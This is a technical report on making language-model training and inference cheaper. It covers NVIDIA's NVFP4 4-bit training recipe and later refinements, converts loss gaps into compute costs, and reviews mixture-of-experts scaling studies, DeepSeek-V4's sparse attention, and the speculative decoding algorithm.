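Most of the arithmetic in training happens in linear layers, which multiply their input X by a matrix of weights W. Each layer needs three matrix multiplications per step, where G is the gradient that arrives from the layer above (how the loss would change if the layer's output changed):

output = X W

input gradient = G Wᵀ

weight gradient = Xᵀ G

Training a linear layer takes three matrix multiplications. One computes the layer's output in the forward pass, and the other two compute the input gradient and the weight gradient in the backward pass. The layer sends the input gradient to the layer below, and the optimizer uses the weight gradient to update the weights. In NVIDIA's recipe, all three multiplications take inputs in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and produce BF16 or 32-bit results. The optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because most updates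 are too small to change a 4-bit number. Attention scores, softmax, normalization, embeddings and the final output layer stay in higher precision.

Simply rounding every linear layer to NVFP4 soon makes training diverge (the loss rises instead of falling). NVIDIA's recipe prevents this with four measures.

Training multiplies by the weights W in the forward pass and by their transpose in the backward pass. If every 16 weights shared a scale, these blocks would run along the rows of W in one pass and along the columns in the other. The two passes would then round the weights differently, and the gradient would belong to a slightly different function from the one the model computed. NVIDIA therefore uses one scale for each 16 × 16 square of weights, which makes the rounded weights identical in both passes but is coarser than one scale per 16 numbers.

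For the weight gradient, the recipe applies a random Hadamard transform, which spreads each outlier over a group of numbers. A Hadamard matrix H contains only +1 and −1, apart from a constant factor. For groups of four, it turns the numbers 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, so a single value no longer determines the scale for the rest. Random sign flips keep regular patterns in the data from surviving the transform. The software applies it to both inputs, and because HᵀH is the identity matrix, the transforms cancel in the product:

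(HX)ᵀ(HG) = XᵀHᵀHG = XᵀG

NVIDIA uses 16 × 16 transforms. In a test on a larger model, 4 × 4 transforms raised the loss and 128 × 128 transforms lowered it only slightly.

Gradients also need unbiased rounding. Rounding to the nearest value always turns 2.25 into 2, and over many thousands of steps such errors can add up in one direction. Stochastic rounding turns 2.25 into 2 three times out of four and into 3 otherwise, so the result averages 2.25. But it adds noise, and when NVIDIA applied it to weights or activations in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, training diverged.

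Finally, the recipe keeps about 15% of the linear layers in BF16, mostly at the end of the network. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, training was stable when the last four blocks were in BF16, but not when the first four were. The last layers tended to have the largest rounding errors in their weight gradients.

### NVIDIA's 10-trillion-token run

NVIDIA tested the recipe by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which summarize earlier text in a fixed-size state. The baseline was a second copy trained in FP8, so the results show the gap to FP8, not to BF16.

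The NVFP4 model's validation loss (its error on text outside the training set) stayed within 1% of the baseline's for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly over 1.5% near the end of training, as the learning rate (the size of each update) fell. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (62.58% and 62.62%). The NVFP4 model did better on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K (92.3% against 89.1%) and worse on the coding tests (56.7% against 59.5% on average).

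Most of the loss gap came from the forward pass. When NVIDIA switched only that pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training, the gap shrank from 1.5% to 0.5%, although this moved only about 6% of the run's computation to BF16. Switching both passes for the same period eliminated the gap. NVIDIA did not report how much faster the 12-billion-parameter run was than its FP8 baseline.

### Better recipes and longer tests

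*Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis et al., 2026) replaced stochastic rounding, which is noisy, with a method called MS-EDEN. It first applies a random Hadamard transform to the gradient in groups of 128 numbers, then rounds every number to the nearest FP4 value. It then calculates a correction factor for each block of 16 to remove the bias this rounding causes. The factors lie between about 0.94 and 1.06, and an FP8 scale cannot represent such small adjustments because neighbouring values can be more than 6% apart. MS-EDEN therefore stochastically rounds the corrected scale rather than every number.

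On normally distributed numbers, MS-EDEN had a mean squared error of 0.0094, compared with 0.0235 for stochastic rounding and 0.0090 for ordinary rounding, so it removes the bias with very little loss of accuracy. *Quartet II* also uses Four Over Six, a technique from earlier work. For each block, the software tries mapping the largest value to both 4 and 6, and keeps the version with the smaller error.

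In a 1.9-billion-parameter model trained on 38 billion tokens, Panferov and colleagues measured a loss gap of 1.44%, compared with 1.92% for NVIDIA's recipe. In a 560-million-parameter model, the gaps were 1.26% and 1.56%. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes another technique that cut the gap from 0.939% to 0.588%, in a study of models with at most 7 billion parameters.

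These gaps come from different models and data, so they are not comparable. Short runs can also be misleading. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two larger models on up to 1 trillion tokens with several recipes. One was a dense hybrid with 8 billion parameters, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. The rankings of the recipes settled only well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Panferov and colleagues' earlier runs stopped at a quarter of that length.

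Agrusa and colleagues combined MS-EDEN for the gradients, Four Over Six for the weights and activations, larger Hadamard transforms, and BF16 for the last 15% of the network. The final loss gap was just under 1.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and under 0.81% for the mixture-of-experts model, which were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. When they trained three copies with the same recipe, the final training losses differed by at most 0.06%, so the improvements are unlikely to be noise.

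With every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens even with the improved recipe. A test that stopped at 100 billion tokens would have missed this failure. The result agrees with NVIDIA's experience, but Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *Dory1.0-4B*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting the first or last layers, then on another 1.5 trillion in BF16. Their design rescales the model's internal vectors to unit length after every layer, which may limit the outliers that destabilize other models. The run is evidence that such training can be stable, but it doesn't establish how large the loss gap was.

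### What a loss gap costs in compute

Standard tests are too noisy to detect a loss gap of about 1%, though NVIDIA and other developers often point out that 4-bit models score about as well on them as BF16 models. For example, NVIDIA trained a Llama 3 8B model on 1 trillion tokens in NVFP4, and it scored 45.6% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, against 46.0% with BF16 training. But when Agrusa and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe, its MMLU-Pro score varied by almost 10% of its value. The loss gap is a more precise measure and can be converted into compute.

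Training loss falls roughly as a power of the compute C that goes into training:

loss ∝ C^(−a)

If a 4-bit model has a loss gap g, it needs (1 + g)^(1/a) times as much training compute to catch up. This depends heavily on a, the exponent of the power law relating loss to compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found an exponent of about 0.05 for language models whose size and training data grow together. In NVIDIA's comparison of 4-bit formats, 36% more tokens lowered the loss gap from 2.5% to 1.5%, which implies a smaller exponent of a = ln(1.025 ÷ 1.015) ÷ ln(1.36) ≈ 0.032. The model's size was fixed, so additional data helped less.

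| Loss gap | Where it occurred | Extra compute if a = 0.05 | Extra compute if a = 0.032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12B model, forward pass in BF16 at the end (against FP8) | 10% | 17% |
| 0.81% | Mixture-of-experts model, 1 trillion tokens | 18% | 29% |
| 1.2% | Dense 8B model, 1 trillion tokens | 27% | 45% |
| 1.5% | 12B model, NVFP4 throughout (against FP8) | 35% | 60% |

A 0.81% gap is therefore equivalent to losing about 15 to 22% of the training compute. These conversions are rough because neither exponent comes from the models in the table. The 12-billion-parameter model probably has an even smaller exponent, because it trained on far more tokens per parameter. If so, even the last column understates the equivalent loss of compute.

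### Measured speed-ups in training

Whole training steps speed up by much less than the ratio of peak throughputs. The tests below include the GB200, which pairs Blackwell GPUs with an NVIDIA processor:

| Model and hardware | Formats | Ratio of peaks | Measured speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, B200 | NVFP4 over BF16 | 4 | 1.59 | NVIDIA |
| 3.3B to 11B, eight B200s | NVFP4 over BF16 | 4 | 1.48 to 1.68 | Panferov and colleagues |
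| 1.1B, one RTX 5090 | NVFP4 over BF16 | 8 | 1.85 | Panferov and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B, four GB200 GPUs | NVFP4 over FP8 | 2 | 1.35 | NVIDIA |
| Llama 3 8B, four GB300 GPUs | NVFP4 over FP8 | 3 | 1.31 | NVIDIA |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 128 GB200 GPUs | NVFP4 over FP8 | 2 | 1.44 | NVIDIA |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 128 GB300 GPUs | NVFP4 over FP8 | 3 | 1.73 | NVIDIA |

The comparisons with FP8 come from NVIDIA's tests with the training library MaxText. In those tests, only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, used NVFP4. Fishman and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model gained about 20% over BF16, less than any model in the table.

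Utilization (MFU) falls as the format gets shorter. In NVIDIA's B200 test, the model reached 1,165 teraFLOP/s in BF16, about 52% of the BF16 peak, and 1,850 teraFLOP/s in NVFP4, 21% of the FP4 peak. Part of the gain came from NVFP4's memory savings, which let each GPU process four sequences at a time instead of two.

Panferov and colleagues' breakdown of a step on the RTX 5090, a consumer Blackwell GPU, explains much of the shortfall. The FP4 multiplications took only 22% of the time. Converting numbers to NVFP4 and computing scales took another 13%, and the remaining 65% went to operations that do not use the format, such as attention, normalization and the output layer. If conversion and computing scales had taken no time, the speed-up would have been about 2.1 instead of 1.85. Larger models spend more of their time on matrix multiplication, which is why the speed-up on the B200 was 1.48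 for the 3.3-billion-parameter model and 1.68 for the one with 11 billion.

If the 8-billion-parameter model trains 1.59 times as fast in 4-bit as in BF16 but needs 27 to 45% more compute to reach the same loss, the net speed-up is only 1.10- to 1.25-fold. FP8 trains 1.33 times as fast as BF16 on the same chip, and NVIDIA describes its loss as very close to that of BF16. On a B200, FP8 may therefore be the better format for a dense model of this size, unless the developer switches to a format with more bits near the end of training. If the loss gap were 0.81% and the 4-bit speed-up were the same, the net speed-up over BF16 would be 1.23- to 1.35-fold, about level with FP8.

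The potential gain is larger for very large models on the GB300. The 1.73-fold speed-up over FP8 for Llama 3.1 405B would still leave a net 1.34-fold gain after a 29% penalty. NVIDIA's accompanying test did not measure the loss gap of such a model over trillions of tokens. It trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama for 10,000 steps, until the loss was about 3.9, and found an average gap of 0.026 to FP8. NVIDIA describes this as no measurable drop in accuracy, but it is 0.7% of the loss, and the run was far too short to predict the final gap.

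### 4-bit weights in inference

Inference is easier to do with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers than training is, because it has no gradients to round. Many developers train a model in a longer format and round its weights afterwards, which is called post-training quantization. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* lists NVFP4 versions of several open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking.

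Storing weights in fewer bits can raise a chip's throughput by a larger factor than the reduction in bits. With a 70-billion-parameter model in FP8, an H100 has room for the KV caches of only about 32 users. In NVFP4 the weights shrink to 39 GB, so about 135 users fit. Each user still gets about 42 tokens per second, but the total rises from about 1,350 to 5,700. This is an upper bound that assumes enough demand to fill the chip.

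Rounding after training can make a model worse. Quantization-aware training uses rounded weights in the forward pass during training, so the optimizer adjusts the model to the rounding errors it will encounter later. According to Doubleword, DeepSeek used this method for DeepSeek-V4. The software rounded the master weights to FP4, converted them back to FP8 without further loss and used DeepSeek's existing FP8 code for the multiplications. The model therefore learned to work with FP4 weights and FP8 activations.

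Fishman and colleagues produced the NVFP4 version of Dory1.0-4B using a variant called quantization-aware distillation, in which the rounded model learns to reproduce the outputs of the original. They used simple post-training quantization for the FP8 version, where rounding errors are smaller.

Hopper chips lack FP4 units, so they must convert FP4 weights to another format before multiplying. Doubleword tested the effect of that format by running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four GH200s, each of which contains a GPU similar to an H100. By default, the inference program vLLM uses kernels that convert the weights to BF16 on the chip. Doubleword replaced them with kernels that convert to FP8, the format used for arithmetic in the model's training. The GPUs still read the weights from memory in 4 bits, but FP8 multiplication has twice the peak throughput of BF16. Output rose from 12,802 to 17,634 tokens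 per second, or 38%.

Faster multiplication helped only because Doubleword ran unusually large batches, of more than about 1,300 sequences. With smaller batches, reading the weights would have taken longer than the BF16 arithmetic. Under sustained load, a power limit held BF16 throughput to 583 teraFLOP/s, below the data sheet's 990, which made arithmetic the bottleneck at a smaller batch size. Switching to FP8 also took engineering work, because the FP8 kernels originally skipped one of the scale factors and ran slowly once Doubleword fixed that. Even after this work, the expert layers' multiplications reached only about 30% of their roofline limit.

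### Formats below 4 bits

Blackwell has no matrix units for formats shorter than 4 bits. A 2- or 3-bit format on existing chips would reduce memory traffic, which could help a memory-bound decoding step, but the chip would have to do the arithmetic in FP4 or a longer format. Training is mostly compute-bound, so it would gain very little.

The loss of accuracy is also likely to grow. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) fits a scaling law to more than 465 training runs, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters trained on up to 26 billion tokens. It treats a model in fewer bits as having fewer effective parameters. It estimates that training needs fewer than 16 bits, but that going below 4 bits would require disproportionately larger models. It also finds that post-training quantization does more damage to models trained on more data, and that extra training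 can eventually make the quantized model worse.

A later paper, *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025), claims in its title that 4-bit training can be optimal. According to Agrusa and colleagues, it separates two effects. Rounding errors in the forward pass make the model's parameters less efficient, while bias in the backward pass makes its training data less efficient. Better rounding, such as MS-EDEN in the backward pass, can therefore move the optimum towards fewer bits. However, Agrusa and colleagues' fully 4-bit model diverged after 300 billion tokens, and Kumar and colleagues' law could not have captured that failure because it was based on much shorter runs.

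Suppose a future chip multiplied 2-bit numbers twice as fast as FP4. Training Panferov and colleagues' 1.1-billion-parameter model, where FP4 multiplications take 22% of the step, would be only 1.12 times as fast. By the two exponents above, this would be worthwhile only if the loss rose by less than 0.4 to 0.6%. If NVFP4 multiplications run three times as fast as in FP8, NVIDIA's speed-up for Llama 3.1 405B on the GB300 implies that they take about 36% of the step. Halving that time would make training 1.22 times as fast, which would be worthwhile only if the loss rose by less than 0.6 to 1.0%. Switching from NVFP4 to MXFP4 saves only a quarter of a bit per number, yet it raised the loss by about 1%.

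## Experiments on models that do less work per token: mixture-of-experts and sparse attention

Shorter number formats make each operation faster, but a developer can also design a model that needs fewer operations per token. DeepSeek's recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token and compare each token with only a small part of the earlier text.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

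In a dense language model, every layer passes each token through attention and then through a feed-forward network, which widens the token's vector, applies a simple function to it and narrows it again. The feed-forward networks account for most of the parameters and arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the feed-forward network with many networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token.

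The layer multiplies the token's vector by a small routing matrix, which gives one score per expert. It selects the experts with the highest scores, runs the token through them and adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

In the standard layout used by Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, a layer whose token vectors have length d has 4d² parameters in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward network. Suppose the experts together have E times as many parameters as that network, but each token still uses only 8d² of them:

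total parameters per layer = (8E + 4)d²

active parameters per layer = 12d²

With E = 64, the model stores 43 times as many parameters as it uses for one token. Its memory requirement depends on the total number of parameters, while the arithmetic depends on the number used, plus a small amount of computation for routing.

According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion (3.1%) of them for each token. Its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion of 671 billion (5.5%). V4-Pro stores 2.4 times as many parameters as V3 but does only 1.3 times as much arithmetic with them per token.

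V4-Pro has 61 layers, according to *deepseek v4 pro*, a page of online notes about the model. Each layer sends a token to 6 of 384 experts and to one shared expert, according to *DeepSeek V4*, an unofficial summary of its architecture. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 weights, or 66 million parameters in total. The experts in all the layers have about 1.55 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. Of the roughly 49 billion parameters that a token uses, 28 billion are in experts, seven per layer, and most of the rest are in attention and the other parts that are always active.

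A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need 33 times as much arithmetic per token as V4-Pro. That ratio overstates the saving, because a parameter that only some tokens use contributes less than one that every token uses. A fair comparison measures how much compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss.

### Compute savings against dense models

Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, found that MoE models matched dense ones with about a quarter of the compute in modest-sized training runs. The advantage shrank at larger scale, though their largest MoE model, with 1.1 trillion parameters, still beat a 6.7-billion-parameter dense model that used the same compute. In 2022, Clark and colleagues concluded that the advantage would disappear above a certain model size.

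Krajewski and colleagues disputed this, because Clark and colleagues had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. They trained more than 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens, with E fixed at 64. They also varied the size of the experts. Splitting every expert into G smaller ones and sending each token to G times as many leaves the arithmetic almost unchanged, but gives the router finer choices. Their results fit this law:

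loss = c + (g ÷ G^γ + a) ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, c is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and the other letters are fitted constants. The law predicts that an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 20 times as many, and that the saving exceeds 40-fold above 10²⁵ FLOPs. The MoE runs used to fit the law took at most about 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the 40-fold figure is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

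*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025), a later study by several of the same researchers, implies a much smaller saving. The researchers trained over 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. They sent each token to a single full-sized expert out of at most 32, and set the learning rate according to both model size and the number of experts. The fitted coefficients imply that a model with 32 experts needs about 2.8 times less compute than a dense model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs, and 3.3 times less at 10²².

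Part of the difference comes from the design, since the 2024 models had more and smaller experts. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests another cause. The 2024 study used the same training settings throughout, which can make a comparison unfair because the best settings change with scale.

Tian and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, tuned the settings for each compute budget and trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They increased the number of experts from 2 to 256 while holding the arithmetic per token constant. The loss fell with every increase and was lowest in the sparsest models, which used 0.8% of their experts for each token. When they varied the size of the experts, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size.

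Their scaling law predicted a saving of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOPs for a model that uses about 3% of its experts per token. To check this, they trained two models on the same 1 trillion tokens: Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. The final losses differed by less than 0.01. If the loss was around 2, a difference of 0.01 is 0.5%, which is equivalent to 10 to 17% of the compute under the conversions used above for low-precision training. That is small compared with a sevenfold saving, so the prediction is fairly secure for this pair of models.

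Although the two models had equal loss, their scores differed widely on some individual tests. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 against 44.0 for the dense model, but it scored 35.7 against 48.0 on the reasoning test BBH and 51.8 against 35.4 on the coding test HumanEval-Plus.

| Study | Models trained | MoE design | Compute saving at equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artetxe and colleagues | Up to 1.1 trillion parameters | Early MoE layers | About 4-fold at modest budgets, less at scale |
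| Krajewski and colleagues | Over 100, up to 3.7 billion parameters | E = 64, experts of varying size | 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOPs, over 40-fold beyond 10²⁵ (predicted) |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | Over 280, up to 2.7 billion active parameters | One expert of up to 32 per token | 2.8-fold at 10²⁰, 3.3-fold at 10²² (from the fitted law) |
| Tian and colleagues | Over 300, up to 28 billion parameters | Many small experts, about 3% active | Over 7-fold near 10²² (predicted, then tested) |

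All of these comparisons are far smaller than the training runs of the largest models. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 265 times as much arithmetic as Tian and colleagues' dense run. It is uncertain whether the saving keeps growing up to that scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in the scaling law, not its exponents. Under those conditions, the saving would be the same multiple at any scale.

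### Where the saving shrinks

MoE models need more training data than dense models. At 10²⁰ FLOPs of training compute, Ludziejewski and colleagues' best dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens. Their best model with 32 experts has 0.67 billion active parameters and trains on 24.9 billion tokens. Ling-mini-beta's loss also fell more slowly at the start of training than that of the dense model it was compared with. If the supply of text is fixed, an MoE model's training may therefore end before it catches up with a dense model.

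Splitting experts into smaller ones eventually stops helping, because the routing matrix must include a score for every expert. When Krajewski and colleagues timed a small model on an A100, splitting each expert into 8 gave the lowest loss for a given training time. With 16, the routing overhead outweighed the benefit.

A tight memory limit can remove the advantage altogether. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for a model that has to fit, with a KV cache of 16,000 tokens, into a given amount of memory:

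| Training compute | 24 GB (one consumer GPU) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² FLOPs | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ FLOPs | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ FLOPs | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A value of 1 means a dense model. With a large training budget and little memory, a dense model works best because it applies all of the few parameters that fit to every token. With smaller budgets, MoE can outperform a dense model of the same size. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion total parameters, and those with two or four experts reached a lower loss than the dense one for the same compute. When generating text, the two-expert model also needed 36% fewer FLOPs per token than the dense one, and the four-expert model needed 61% fewer.

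Designers have some freedom to reduce the memory an MoE model needs. In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) trained over 670 MoE models with 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Three designs with nearly the same arithmetic per token had total parameter counts between 5.3 and 10 billion. The range of designs with close to the lowest loss widened with scale, so developers of large models can probably use fewer experts with little increase in loss.

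### What idle experts cost on real chips

Every study in the first table measures compute in FLOPs, and Tian and colleagues note that this can differ from running time. An MoE model usually gets fewer useful FLOPs per second out of a chip than a dense model does.

The idle experts still occupy memory. With its experts stored in FP4, V4-Pro takes up about 800 GB, which would fill ten H100s even without KV caches. A dense model with 49 billion parameters in FP8 does the same amount of arithmetic per token and fits on one H100.

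The chips also have to read those weights, so an MoE model needs a larger batch than a dense one to become compute-bound. On H100s that do the arithmetic in FP8, reading V4-Pro's weights takes longer than the arithmetic until about 4,800 users share a step. For the dense 70-billion-parameter model, the two times were equal at 295 users.

Routing also splits a batch into small pieces. If 4,096 tokens arrive at a V4-Pro layer, each expert receives 64 on average. At that size, DeepSeek's matrix kernels run at less than a fifth of the H800's FP8 peak. Expert parallelism can avoid such small batches by placing a few experts on each chip and sending it those experts' tokens from all the other chips.

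This creates all-to-all traffic, in which every chip sends data to every other chip twice per layer. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a condition for when the traffic slows the model down. With token vectors of length h and an expert of width w, processing one token in one expert takes 6hw FLOPs and moves 3h bytes, h on the way there in FP8 and 2h on the way back in BF16. The ratio is 2w, or 6,144 FLOPs per byte for V4-Pro. An H100 working at its full FP8 peak would therefore need about 320 GB/s in each direction. Its NVLink bandwidth is 450 GB/s each way (the usual figure of 900 GB/s counts both directions), which is enough. The H800 has only 200 GB/s each way, so the traffic would slow it down at peak, although real kernels run well below peak and need less bandwidth.

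A fast link only helps if the chip can calculate while it communicates. DeepSeek wrote a single kernel that divides the experts into small groups. While the chip computes one group, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this kernel ran general inference workloads 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong kernels that kept the steps separate.

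Uneven routing wastes further time, because a layer finishes only when its busiest chip does. If that chip receives 1.5 times the average number of tokens, the chips are idle for a third of the time on average. Developers therefore train routers to spread tokens evenly. V4 keeps DeepSeek-V3's balancing method and adds a small penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text. In its first few layers, a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts. Tian and colleagues report that poor balance also raises the loss, and that using ordinary dense networks in the first one to three layers reduces the imbalance with almost no drawback.

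These losses can cancel a large part of the saving. If a dense model trains at 40% MFU and an MoE model at 25%, a sevenfold reduction in FLOPs becomes a 4.4-fold reduction in chip-hours.

### Attention that reads less of the context

Mixture-of-experts reduces the arithmetic of the feed-forward layers but not that of attention. The arithmetic of attention and the KV cache both grow with the length of the text. In a common design, each layer stores eight pairs of key and value vectors per token, with 128 numbers in each vector, and all the attention heads share them. With 61 layers and BF16 numbers, the cache takes 250 KB per token, or 25 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

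DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one short vector per token in each layer and derives the keys and values for every head from it. This vector and a small extra key together contain 576 numbers, so the cache takes 70 KB per token, 3.6 times less, and a chip can serve more users at once. But each new token attends to every earlier one, so the arithmetic still grows with the length of the text.

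DeepSeek Sparse Attention, introduced in DeepSeek-V3.2 in 2025, limits how much attention computation grows as the text gets longer. A small component called the indexer gives every earlier token a relevance score, and full attention uses only the highest-scoring tokens. The indexer uses little compute, but it still has to score all the earlier tokens for each new one.

V4 shortens the list that the indexer has to search. In its compressed sparse attention, a learned weighted sum merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one. The indexer then scores each merged entry s by comparing a few short query vectors q with the entry's key k:

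score of s = sum over indexer heads of (weight × max(0, q · k))

In some layers, V4 attends to the 1,024 entries with the highest scores and to the last 128 tokens, which it keeps uncompressed. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the merged entries. With 1 million tokens of text, the first type of layer scores 250,000 entries and attends to about 1,150, while the second type attends to about 7,900. Standard attention would use all 1 million tokens in every layer. V4 also runs the indexer, which scores the entries, in FP4 and stores most of the cache in FP8.

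DeepSeek estimates that, at a context of 1 million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's FLOPs per token and 10% of its KV cache. V4-Pro's cache is about 2% as large as that of the common eight-pair design, or roughly 5 GB instead of 250 GB. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's FLOPs per token, partly because it has only 13 billion active parameters.

The saving applies to long texts. V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters alone require about 98 billion FLOPs per token. If that is at most 27% of V3.2's total, attention must account for at least four-fifths of V3.2's arithmetic at 1 million tokens. On short texts, where attention takes little computation, V4-Pro probably does more arithmetic per token than V3.2.

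These figures are calculations, and chips may not achieve the full gain. Inference programs usually divide the KV cache into uniform blocks, but V4's layers produce entries of different sizes that expire at different times. DeepSeek had to design a new cache layout and matching kernels, and other operators need equivalent software before they can benefit.

The evidence on how sparse attention affects quality is weaker than the evidence for MoE. When DeepSeek introduced sparse attention, it trained an experimental model with settings matched to its predecessor's and reported similar benchmark scores for the two. V4-Flash's base model beats V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's internal benchmarks, despite using about a third as many parameters per token. But V4 also has a new optimizer and new connections between layers, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

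DeepSeek has since reduced the work per token further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network. The model uses 16 billion of them per token in decode and 8 billion in prefill, because most prompt tokens skip much of the network. Layers also share cache entries and reuse each other's selections, which reduces memory use and the indexer's work.

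### Whether these count as throughput gains

A chip's throughput is MFU × peak ÷ FLOPs per token, and MoE and sparse attention reduce the FLOPs per token. If Ling-mini-beta ran at the same MFU as the dense model, a chip would process about seven times as many tokens with the MoE model. In practice the MoE model's MFU would probably be lower, so effective compute would rise while utilization fell.

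There is a good case for counting this as a throughput gain, because a sparser model lets someone with a fixed stock of chips produce more output at a given quality. The gain is also hard to credit to the model or the software alone. DeepSeek, for example, trains its models with FP4 expert weights and writes kernels for their particular layers.

A faster kernel speeds up models that already exist, while a sparser design requires a new training run. Training V4-Pro took at least 10²⁵ FLOPs, or about 7 million H100-hours at 40% of the BF16 peak. Developers may also use the saved compute to run a better model instead of generating more tokens, as DeepSeek partly did when it raised the active parameters from 37 to 49 billion. Many forecasts already include a separate estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. MoE is part of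 that progress, so multiplying the estimate by the throughput gain from MoE would count MoE twice.

Gains from mixture-of-experts and sparse attention count toward effective compute, not utilization, because effective compute holds model quality constant but lets model design vary. An estimate should list these gains separately from those due to kernels and number formats, measure them in chip-hours saved rather than FLOPs saved, and leave them out of any other term for algorithmic progress. An operator who has to keep serving an existing dense model gains nothing until someone trains a replacement.

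## Speculative decoding: the algorithm and its measured speed-ups

Ordinary decoding leaves the matrix units almost idle when a chip serves few users. For one user of the 70-billion-parameter model on an H100, each pass spends 20.9 milliseconds reading memory and only 0.07 milliseconds on arithmetic. Speculative decoding uses some of that idle capacity by having the full model check several tokens in one pass. These tokens are guessed beforehand with little compute, and each correct guess saves a pass. The method doesn't change the model or, in its exact form, the probabilities of its outputs.

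### Why checking five tokens takes about as long as generating one

Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, identify three operations that take up most of the decoding time when a large model runs on several chips: reading the weights for the matrix layers, reading the KV cache for attention, and exchanging results between chips after each layer. The chip reads the same weights and cache whether it processes one token or five. The exchanges carry so little data that their duration depends on the connection's delay, not its bandwidth. In the example above, the arithmetic for five tokens takes 0.35 milliseconds, still far less than the reading time.

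Launching and synchronizing kernels also adds a fixed delay to every pass. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) give the example of GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model. In NVFP4, the memory bandwidth of eight B200s would allow about 3,047 tokens per second for a single user without speculative decoding. The fastest conventional software reached only 181 on a rack of GB300s with 8,000-token prompts, even with speculative decoding. Speculative decoding reduces the total delay because it needs fewer passes and therefore fewer kernel launches.

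### The algorithm and why it is exact

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen and colleagues developed the method independently. It has four steps:

1. A small draft model generates k tokens one at a time. For each token x, the software records q(x), the probability that the draft model gave it.
2. The full model processes all k tokens in one pass. This gives its own probabilities, p, for each drafted position and for the one after the last.
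3. The software goes through the drafted tokens in order and keeps each one with probability min(1, p(x) ÷ q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement, with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). If it keeps every drafted token, it samples one extra token from p.

Each pass therefore produces between 1 and k + 1 tokens. To see why the output follows p exactly, consider the two ways a token x can appear. The draft model can propose it and the software can keep it:

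q(x) × min(1, p(x) ÷ q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

Or the software can reject the drafted token and choose x as the replacement. The probability of a rejection is the sum of max(0, p − q) over all tokens. The replacement step divides by this same sum, so the sum cancels and leaves max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the two gives

min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

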